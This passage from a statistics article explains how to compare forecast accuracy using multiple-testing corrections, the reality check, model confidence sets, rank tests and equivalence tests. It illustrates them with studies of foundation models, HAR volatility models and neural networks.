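| TimesFM 2.5 | Foundation | 0.997 | 38.5% | 98% |
| HAR | Econometric | 0.999 | 34.2% | 92% |
| Log-HAR | Econometric | 1.000 | 32.9% | 94% |
| Chronos-Bolt, small version | Foundation | 1.057 | 11.1% | 6% |
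| HAR-J | Econometric | 1.181 | 13.5% | 92% |
| Lag-Llama | Foundation | 1.535 | 0.0% | 50% |

Brini's tests are two-sided. If all 17 models were equally accurate, such a test at the 5% level would wrongly favour each side 2.5% of the time, so each model would have an average of 20 false wins and 20 false losses. With one-sided tests in its favour, a model would average 40 false wins. TTM's 363 wins are far above the 20 expected by chance.

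A model that is less accurate than its opponents has fewer than 20 false wins on average, so subtracting 20 from a model's wins would not give the number of genuine ones. For example, the larger version of Chronos-Bolt won only 1.4% of its tests, or about 11, at the 22-day horizon. The number of false wins can also vary a great deal around its average, because all 16 tests of a model on one asset use the same forecast losses for that model, and a lucky period can produce several wins at once.

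A win rate also depends on the opponents. Many of TTM's wins came against weak models, so they are little evidence that it beats Log-HAR. Compared directly with Log-HAR, TTM had the lower loss on 37 assets one day ahead, 31 at five days and 32 at 22 days. If the assets were independent, these counts would be 3.4, 1.7 and 2.0 standard deviations above the 25 expected if each model were equally likely to win. With a correlation of 0.3 between wins, none would be more than 0.9 standard deviations above 25.

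Brini also ran a test that allows for correlation between assets. It measures the benefit to an investor who adjusts a position every day to keep its volatility constant, averages that benefit over the 50 assets each day, and applies a DM test to the daily series. One day ahead and before trading costs, using TTM instead of Log-HAR was worth 2.1 basis points (0.021%) of wealth a year, which was significant at the 5% level. An equal-weight average of the two forecasts was worth less, 1.6 basis points, but its gain was significant on 42 individual assets, compared with 28 for TTM. The combined forecast always lies between the other two, so its difference from Log-HAR is smaller and usually less noisy. Ranking the methods by the number of significant gains would therefore favor the one with the smaller average gain.

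Six of the nine foundation models had a higher average loss ratio than Log-HAR at every horizon. TTM was the only one with a ratio below 1 at all three horizons, by 1.1% to 1.6%, and most of this advantage at the two shorter horizons came from the level of its forecasts. All the models underpredicted variance on average, which QLIKE penalises heavily, but TTM did so less than Log-HAR. When Brini rescaled each model's forecasts using that model's recent errors, TTM's loss was 1.6% higher than Log-HAR's at one and five days and 1.8% lower at 22 days.

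Brini also concludes that choosing the right foundation model matters more than choosing the right class of model, since the foundation models' one-day loss ratios range from 0.984 to 1.535. The econometric models' ratios also vary widely, from 0.999 to 1.264, so the choice of model matters within either class.

### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

When a study runs many tests, the analyst can make each one stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, $m$. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power:

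1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to $0.05/1$.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the hypotheses before it.

Whatever the dependence between the tests, the chance of even one false rejection is at most 5%, provided that the individual p-values are valid.

That standard is very strict when $m$ is large. With 800 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00006, which requires a difference of about four standard errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. The analyst compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/m$, finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

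The methods give different answers for these six invented p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five results are significant at the 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four, Holm three and Bonferroni one.

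Holm suits a study in which a single false claim would be a serious problem. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a large screening study, where a few errors among many findings are tolerable. But the usual guarantee for the false discovery rate requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, which comparisons among the same 17 models may not satisfy. A version that is valid under any dependence divides all the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 7.3 for 800 tests.

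Brini applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each model's 800 tests. Every win rate fell, but TTM stayed ahead of Log-HAR at one and five days. At 22 days, where Log-HAR had led by 27.4% to 23.4%, the two models tied after the correction.

### Does any model beat the benchmark?

A researcher who tries many models against one benchmark and reports the best has selected a lucky result as well as, perhaps, a good model. White's reality check, published in 2000, allows for this search. Its null hypothesis is that none of the candidates has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. With the benchmark as forecast 1, so that positive loss differences favour the candidate, the steps are:

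1. Compute each candidate's mean loss difference $\bar d_k$, and take the largest value of $\sqrt{T}\,\bar d_k$.
2. Resample blocks of dates, using the same dates for every candidate so that their correlations survive.
3. In each resample, subtract each candidate's original mean from its new mean, multiply by $\sqrt{T}$ and record the largest result.
4. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this maximum is at least as large as the original one.

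Resampling all the candidates together makes the correction no stricter than necessary. With 16 independent candidates, the best must be about 2.73 standard errors ahead of the benchmark for a 5% test to reject. If all 16 made nearly identical forecasts, a lead of 1.645 standard errors would be enough, as in a single one-sided test.

The reality check loses power when the candidates include poor or very noisy models. Suppose the best of ten candidates has an advantage of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01, and another has no advantage and a standard error of 0.10. The noisy candidate's advantage exceeds 0.04 by chance in about 34% of resamples, so the p-value is about 0.34 even though the best candidate is four standard errors ahead.

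Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, makes two changes to the reality check. It divides each mean loss difference by its standard error before taking the maximum, which would reduce the p-value in this example to about 0.0003 if the candidates were independent. It also prevents clearly inferior models from raising the critical value. The reality check treats every candidate as exactly as good as the benchmark, whereas Hansen's test keeps a candidate's negative mean in the resamples if the candidate is more than $\sqrt{2\log\log T}$ standard errors worse than the benchmark. With 1,764 forecasts, that cutoff is about 2.0.

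Rejecting the null in either test shows that at least one candidate beats the benchmark, but doesn't establish which others do. The correction covers only the models included in the test, so the analyst needs to include every model tried, even those discarded earlier. If the candidates contain the benchmark as a special case, a claim about true parameters requires the bootstrap for nested models instead.

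### The model confidence set

Sometimes there is no natural benchmark and the analyst wants to know which models could be the best. The model confidence set, developed by Hansen, Lunde and Nason, starts with all the models and removes them one at a time:

1. Test the hypothesis that all remaining models have the same expected loss. A common statistic is the largest absolute t-statistic among all their pairwise loss differences, with critical values from resampled blocks of dates.
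2. If the test rejects, remove the worst model. With this statistic, it is the one with the higher loss in the pair that produced the largest value.
3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects.

At the 10% level, in large samples, the final set contains the model with the lowest expected loss at least 90% of the time. If several models tie for the best, it contains all of them at least that often. The models in the set need not be good or equally accurate. When the data are uninformative, the test stops rejecting early and leaves poor models in the set.

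Brini computed a 90% confidence set for each asset. One day ahead, the set included HAR-J for 92% of assets, although its average loss ratio was 1.181, and the small version of Chronos-Bolt for only 6%, although its ratio was 1.057. HAR-J's losses are much noisier relative to those of its competitors. A separate DM test found HAR-J significantly worse than Log-HAR on only 11 assets, and the confidence set still included it for eight of them because the set must allow for 136 pairs of models. Inclusion therefore depends on how clearly the data show a model to be inferior, not just on the size of its average loss.

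The choice of loss can have the same effect. Under squared error, the 90% sets of Yao and colleagues included their model on all 17 indices and each of its five rivals on 12 or 13. Under QLIKE, the sets included their model on 15 indices and each rival on at most four. The forecasts were the same under both losses, so the rivals' frequent inclusion under squared error is weak evidence that they are competitive.

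Adding candidates can change the set too. When Brini added four combinations of existing forecasts, Log-HAR's inclusion rate one day ahead fell from 94% to 58%, and TTM's fell from 100% to 90%. The equal-weight average of TTM and Log-HAR was in the set for every asset. Its average loss was only 2.2% below Log-HAR's, but the difference between their losses has relatively little noise because the combination is half Log-HAR.

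Even a model that was truly best on all 50 assets could be missing from five of the 90% sets on average. Differences between inclusion rates such as 92%, 94% and 100% are therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

### Average ranks across datasets

Machine-learning papers often rank the models on each dataset and compare their average ranks. The Friedman test asks whether the averages differ by more than chance. With $k$ models, $N$ datasets and an average rank of $R_j$ for model $j$, the statistic is

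$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2 ,$$

which has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom if every ordering of the models is equally likely. If the test rejects, the Nemenyi test declares two models different when their average ranks differ by more than

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} ,$$

where $q$ depends on the number of models and allows for all the pairwise comparisons. At the 5% level it is 2.73 for five models and 3.22 for eleven.

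Ranks prevent one dataset with huge losses from dominating, but they discard the size of every difference. They also make the comparison of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose models A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets, so both have an average rank of 1.5. If we then add three models that fall between A and B wherever A wins, and behind both wherever B wins, A ranks first on 10 datasets and second on the other 10, so its average stays at 1.5. B ranks fifth on the first 10 and first on the rest, so its average rises to 3. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the Nemenyi threshold of 1.36, so A now counts as significantly better than B, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

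An analyst interested in models A and B should compare their losses directly and use Holm's method to correct for the number of such comparisons. The rank tests also assume independent datasets, so they can reject the null hypothesis too often when assets are correlated.

### Ten tasks, eleven models and two significant results

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared six foundation models with five neural networks trained separately on each stock. The models forecast the daily returns of five large US companies over the next 20 trading days, from ten starting dates. Each company's ordinary and log returns were separate tasks, making ten in total. Foundation models had the lowest mean absolute error in eight of them.

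Ordinary and log returns are almost identical at a daily frequency, so the ten tasks amount to about five, of which foundation models won about four. If all eleven models were equally good, a foundation model would win any given task with probability 6/11. The chance of at least four wins in five independent tasks would then be about 25%. Treating all ten tasks as independent makes eight wins look less likely, at about 9%.

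The average ranks are no more conclusive. They were 2.9 for Moirai-2.0, 3.1 for TimesFM-2.5, and 5.4 for KAN, the lowest-ranked of the six models listed. With eleven models and ten tasks, the Nemenyi test requires two average ranks to differ by at least 4.8, so it couldn't separate any of these six models even if the tasks were independent.

A win also meant only that a model had a lower error than the other ten. In six of the ten tasks, the winner did worse than a forecast of zero. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin list ten one-sided DM tests against the zero forecast, and two have p-values below 0.05: Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google, both at 0.0421. Holm's method raises these to 0.42 and the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 0.21. Correcting for ten tests is still too mild, because five of them involve the model that had already won on that stock. A reality check on all eleven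 models would account for this selection.

The paper credits the two models with a "robust ability to extract signal", but also calls the significant results exploratory and says that improvement over the zero forecast is rare. The cautious reading fits the evidence better. For Google, the paper reports a 23% reduction in mean absolute error. If returns were normally distributed, this would mean the model explained about 40% of their variance, but the paper cites typical values below 1%. A gain this large is a reason to check the data before running any significance test.

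The models may not have been scored on the same outcomes for Apple's log returns. TimesFM-2.5 has a mean absolute error of 0.0104 and is reported as 2.9% worse than the zero forecast, while Chronos has a higher error, 0.0121, but is reported as 0.5% better. These figures imply two different errors for the zero forecast, 0.0101 and 0.0121. Either averaging percentage improvements over the ten starting dates or scoring the models on different outcomes could explain the reversal. If the outcomes differed, TimesFM-2.5's win on Apple would not be a valid comparison, even after a correction for multiple comparisons.

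## When a non-significant difference supports equivalence

Suppose forecast 1's average loss is 0.010 higher than forecast 2's, with a standard error of 0.015, and forecast 2's own average loss is 1. A DM test gives a p-value of 0.50, so it does not reject equal accuracy. But the 95% confidence interval for the expected loss difference runs from −0.019 to 0.039, so forecast 1 could plausibly be 2% better or 4% worse. The data fit a true difference of 0.020 exactly as well as zero, since both are 0.010 from the estimate.

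### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before interpreting a non-significant result, the analyst should calculate how large a difference the test could have detected. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the mean loss difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to reject in 80% of samples, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). With a standard error of 0.015, the detectable difference is 0.042, or about 4% of forecast 2's loss. The test would usually miss a much smaller difference.

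With only five fold means, the critical value rises to 2.78 and the standard error is uncertain. A t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is about 1.7 times the standard deviation between folds, or 3.8 standard errors. If the true difference were one standard deviation, the better forecast would win in about 84% of folds, but the test would be non-significant about 60% of the time.

The analyst should calculate power for a difference that would matter in practice, because power at the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value.

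### How much data an improvement needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts to see how large a gap chance can produce. He varied the correlation between the two forecasts' errors and the autocorrelation of each error series. The table shows the ratio of the larger mean squared error to the smaller that a one-sided 5% test requires, with normally distributed errors:

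| Correlation between forecasts' errors | Autocorrelation | $T=20$ | $T=40$ | $T=80$ | $T=160$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

A ratio of 1.25 means that the better forecast's mean squared error is 20% lower, which Ashley calls a 25% improvement. He concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 outcomes to be significant. The number depends heavily on how correlated the forecast errors are. Without autocorrelation, it is about 160 if the correlation is 0.5, but only a little over 40 if the correlation is 0.9, because most of the noise then cancels out of the loss difference.

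These thresholds apply to the observed ratio. If the true ratio were exactly at the threshold, the test would miss the improvement about half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 2.3 times as much data, which is roughly 370 outcomes if the correlation is 0.5 and 95 if it is 0.9.

One of Ashley's examples uses 96 quarterly forecasts of US stock-price growth. A simple time-series model had a mean squared error 8% below that of a constant-growth forecast (DM p-value 0.22) and 16% below that of a no-change forecast (DM p-value 0.06). A researcher who read the first result as "no difference" would be dismissing an 8% improvement that 24 years of data were not enough to confirm.

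*Non-nested Model Selection/Validation*, an earlier paper on the same problem, reports that researchers typically reserved only 5 to 20 periods for evaluation, too few to credibly detect reductions of 20% to 30%.

### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim of equivalence, the analyst has to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the forecasts differ by at least some margin $\Delta$, and the data have to reject it:

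$$H_0: |E[d_t]| \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |E[d_t]| < \Delta .$$

The usual method, which marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a software tutorial, also describes, is to run two one-sided tests:

1. Choose the equivalence margin $\Delta$ before seeing the results.
2. Subtract $\Delta$ from every loss difference and test, at the 5% level, whether the mean is below zero.
3. Add $\Delta$ to every original loss difference and test, at the 5% level, whether the mean is above zero.
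4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ gives the same decision as the two one-sided tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction. Running two tests needs no correction because the true difference can't be both above $\Delta$ and below $-\Delta$, so at most one rejection can be false.

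Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance or autocovariances of the loss differences, so any DM program that offers one-sided tests can carry out the steps above.

The table applies both kinds of test to four invented results, with a benchmark loss of 1 and a margin of 0.020:

| Observed difference | Standard error | p-value for equal accuracy | 90% interval | Significantly different | Equivalent |
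|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.50 | −0.015 to 0.035 | No | No |
| 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.002 to 0.018 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.69 | −0.006 to 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.014 to 0.046 | Yes | No |

The first row is the example that opened this section. The second row has the same observed difference but a standard error one-third as large, which requires about nine times as much data. Forecast 2 is then significantly better, but the forecasts are still equivalent because the advantage is almost certainly too small to matter.

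In the first row, no observed difference could have established equivalence, because the interval is 0.049 wide and the region inside the margin is only 0.040 wide. To have an 80% chance of claiming equivalence when the forecasts are exactly equally accurate, the analyst needs a standard error of about 0.0068 (the margin divided by 2.9). If the true difference is half the margin, the analyst needs a standard error of about 0.0040 for the same 80% chance.

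Five folds are rarely enough to show equivalence. The 90% interval extends 0.95 between-fold standard deviations on either side of the mean difference, so it cannot fit within a smaller margin.

An equivalence test needs a reliable standard error as much as a DM test does. If the standard error is too small, the interval is too narrow and the analyst will claim equivalence too often. A standard error that is too large makes a non-significant DM result more likely but equivalence harder to claim. The fixed-smoothing critical values and the methods for correlated assets therefore apply here too.

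Two forecasts with equivalent average losses aren't necessarily interchangeable, because a combination of them may still beat both. An analyst also can't infer equivalence from two encompassing tests that both fail to reject, or from finding two models in the same model confidence set.

### Setting the margin

The economist Fitzgerald calls the choice of equivalence margin a subjective judgement that will differ between applications. In forecasting, costs can make the choice less arbitrary.

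Suppose an electricity supplier pays €5 for every megawatt-hour of error in its hourly demand forecast. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, each extra megawatt-hour of mean absolute error costs €43,800. If a complex model costs €8,760 a year more to run than a simple one, it pays for itself only if it lowers the mean absolute error by at least 0.2 megawatt-hours. A natural margin for deciding whether the simple model is good enough is therefore 0.2 megawatt-hours.

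When costs are unknown, the analyst can compare the margin with the benchmark's improvement over a naive forecast. If the naive forecast has a loss of 1.10 and the benchmark has a loss of 1, then with a margin of 0.020 a new forecast could lose up to a fifth of that improvement and still count as equivalent to the benchmark.

A margin that looks small can still be too wide. A good model of daily stock returns may explain less than 1% of the variance, so with a margin of 2% of the mean squared error, it would count as equivalent to a forecast of zero.

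If the margin is a percentage of the benchmark's loss, the analyst also has to allow for uncertainty about that loss. With a 2% margin, this means testing whether the mean of $L_{1,t} - 1.02\,L_{2,t}$ is below zero and the mean of $L_{1,t} - 0.98\,L_{2,t}$ is above zero, where $L_{1,t}$ is the competing forecast's loss and $L_{2,t}$ is the benchmark's.

Readers may prefer a different margin, so the analyst should always report the interval. The smallest margin that would have supported equivalence is the distance from zero to the interval's farther end, which is 0.035 in the first row of the table and 0.018 in the second.

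### When only one direction matters

The electricity supplier doesn't mind if the simple model is much better, so it needs a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the simple model's forecast is worse by less than the margin. With that forecast as forecast 1, the analyst checks that the upper end of the 90% interval is below $\Delta$.

Suppose the observed difference is −0.010, in favour of the new forecast, with a standard error of 0.015. The 90% interval runs from −0.035 to 0.015. With a margin of 0.020, the new forecast is non-inferior, although it is neither significantly better nor equivalent.

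*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) tests a null hypothesis of "no inferior forecast accuracy", which can be confused with a non-inferiority test. Under this null, the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than the alternative's. A short, noisy sample favours this null because it makes rejection harder. In a non-inferiority test, the null is that the forecast is worse by at least the margin, so the same difficulty in rejecting it makes non-inferiority harder to show.

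### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian analyst calculates the probability that the true difference lies inside the margin, known in this literature as the region of practical equivalence. Benavoli and co-authors popularised the approach for comparing machine-learning classifiers, using a region of plus or minus one percentage point of accuracy.

With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible before seeing the data, the first row of the table gives a 72% probability of practical equivalence, a 25% probability that forecast 1 is worse by more than 0.020 and a 2% probability that it is better by more than 0.020. In the second row, the probability of equivalence is 98%. A p-value does not give the probability that the forecasts are equivalent.

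These probabilities also depend on the prior. If the analyst expects differences to be small and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.010, the probability of equivalence in the first row is 98% instead of 72%. But it was already 95% under the prior alone, so the data contributed little. An analyst who claims equivalence this way should report the probability before and after seeing the data.

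### Neural networks and the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. They trained each of 24 neural-network designs 30 times. No design had a lower average root mean squared error than the naive forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's.

They then took the best LSTM and the best of the simpler recurrent networks (RNNs), averaged the forecasts of ten trained copies of each, and ran DM tests on 966 days. The networks are forecast 1, so positive values favour the naive forecast, whose root mean squared error was 53.16 index points. The last three rows follow from the published figures:

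| | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 53.90 | 53.71 |
| Mean loss difference | 79.5 | 58.5 |
| DM statistic | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| p-value | 0.178 | 0.250 |
| Standard error | 58.9 | 50.9 |
| 95% interval | −36 to 195 | −41 to 158 |
| 90% interval, as a share of the naive mean squared error | −0.6% to 6.2% | −0.9% to 5.0% |

A reader can recover the 95% confidence interval from any published DM statistic, because the standard error is the observed mean difference divided by the statistic. The interval is $1 \pm 1.96/DM$ times the observed difference. For a statistic of 1.35, it runs from −0.45 to 2.45 times that difference.

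Sitaula and Opitz write that the test set "lacks the statistical power to demonstrate any meaningful difference", and also that failing to reject the null hypothesis is informative because it means the networks add no detectable value to the naive forecast.

The first interpretation is right about equivalence. The LSTM could be 6% worse than the naive forecast, so calling them equally accurate would require a margin of more than 6%. The test had 80% power only for differences of about 5.8% of the naive forecast's mean squared error.

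The second is partly right, but because of where the intervals lie, not because the test failed to reject. The 90% intervals exclude any improvement larger than 0.6% for the LSTM and 0.9% for the RNN. If the LSTM's mean loss difference had been exactly zero with the same standard error, the p-value would have been 1, but an improvement of up to 3.4% would have remained plausible. For daily returns, even an improvement too small for this test to exclude could be valuable.

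If the loss differences stayed as noisy as the LSTM's, detecting a 1% difference with 80% power would take about 33,000 trading days, or 130 years. A forecast that captured exactly 1% of the variance would probably need far fewer days, because it would stay close to the naive forecast and their loss differences would be less noisy. With normal errors of constant variance, about 3,100 days would be enough.

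### Should a test choose the forecast?

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that significance tests are the wrong tool for choosing a model, even if they have plenty of power. A forecaster has to use some model, and a non-significant difference doesn't determine which one. There is often no reason to favour the simpler model, because a more complex one takes little effort to run. Exactly equal accuracy is also implausible, since every model is a different approximation to a complicated economy. Needless complexity already increases out-of-sample errors through estimation error, so requiring significance as well penalises it twice.

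Kunst simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock. He compared a model that used only the previous value with one that used only the previous shock. Averaged over the coefficients he tried, a 5% DM test found no significant difference about 90% of the time. But each test used only ten forecasts, so low power explains much of this result.

He also measured how well each selection rule forecast, and the results partly contradicted his argument. Keeping the previous-value model unless a rival was significantly better generally produced more accurate forecasts than choosing the model with the lowest past error. But the previous-value model happened to be a robust default. When the previous-shock model was the default, testing made forecasts worse for series that depended mainly on their previous value and better for most others. Choosing by AIC on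 the training data worked best for series that depended strongly on their previous value.

Costantini and Kunst revisited the question with longer evaluation samples, usually half of a sample of 50 to 200 observations. They compared picking the model with the lower past error with keeping the simpler model unless the complex one is significantly better at the 5% level. They found that the first rule behaves roughly like a significance test at the 15% to 20% level.

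When the complex model contained the simpler one, testing with bootstrap critical values improved forecasts with 50 observations if the simpler model was correct or nearly so. With 100 observations, forecasts were mostly better without a test. When both models were usually wrong, a DM test with normal critical values generally improved forecasts with 100 observations, but the benefit shrank with 200.

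Their other two designs imitated real economic series. The table shows the mean squared errors, with those for output growth multiplied by 10,000:

| Simulated series | Observations | Lower past error | Simpler model unless DM test rejects | Always the simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output growth | 100 | 1.113 | 1.112 | 1.115 |
| US output growth | 200 | 1.041 | 1.038 | 1.037 |
| UK inflation | 100 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
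| UK inflation | 200 | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

For output growth, the test made almost no difference. With 100 observations, it improved the forecast in 123 of 1,000 series and worsened it in 122. For inflation, the errors reported in the paper are lower with the test at both sample sizes, although the paper's conclusion describes testing as harmful. The simpler model was the better choice for inflation, and the test kept it in at least 93% of series.

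So the value of testing depends largely on the quality of the default. Suppose forecast 2's true advantage is one standard error. Picking the forecast with the lower average loss selects forecast 2 about 84% of the time. Keeping forecast 1 unless a two-sided 5% test favours forecast 2 selects forecast 2 only 17% of the time. If forecast 1 is better by the same amount, the lower-loss rule is wrong 16% of the time and the testing rule almost never. If each forecast is equally likely to be better by this amount, the testing rule is wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 16% for the lower-loss rule.

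If switching models is expensive, the forecaster should compare the expected improvement with the cost of switching. If most new models have turned out to be only slightly better or worse than the old one, a large advantage in a short sample is probably exaggerated, and the forecaster should reduce the estimate before making this comparison.

### Making a claim about a forecast

Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, makes almost the opposite objection. He accepts that tests might help within a forecasting procedure, for example to decide whether to adjust for seasonality, but wants researchers to stop using them to report findings. He recommends effect sizes, confidence intervals, replications and meta-analyses instead.

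Armstrong's main example is the M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on a large collection of series. A combination of three methods had an error 4.7% lower than its typical component's. Koning and co-authors later ran significance tests and concluded that the competition had not proved the combination statistically superior. Armstrong replied that they had tested whether the combination beat all of its components, including the best, even though forecasters rarely know in advance which one will be best. In 30 earlier studies, combining had reduced errors by an average of 12.5% compared with the typical component.

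This is a good argument against testing the wrong hypothesis, but a confidence interval for the wrong comparison would have been just as misleading. Armstrong's advice to report intervals is also closer to testing than it sounds, because a reader can use an interval to carry out both a significance test and an equivalence test.

In *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted*, his reply to three commentators on the paper, Armstrong reports that all three agreed that researchers often misuse tests and that readers misinterpret them, but two rejected his claim that tests are unnecessary even when used properly. *Diary For Statistical War Correspondents on the Latest Ban on Speech* (2019), a blog post from a wider debate about significance testing, argues that abandoning thresholds could make it easier for researchers to put a favourable spin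 on non-significant results.

Choosing a forecast requires less evidence than making a claim about its accuracy. In the example that opened this section, forecast 2's average loss was lower by 0.010, with a standard error of 0.015. With a flat prior, the probability that forecast 2 is better is about 75%. If the two cost the same, a forecaster who must pick one should use forecast 2. A researcher with the same data could not claim either that forecast 2 is more accurate or that the two are equivalent within a margin of 0.020.
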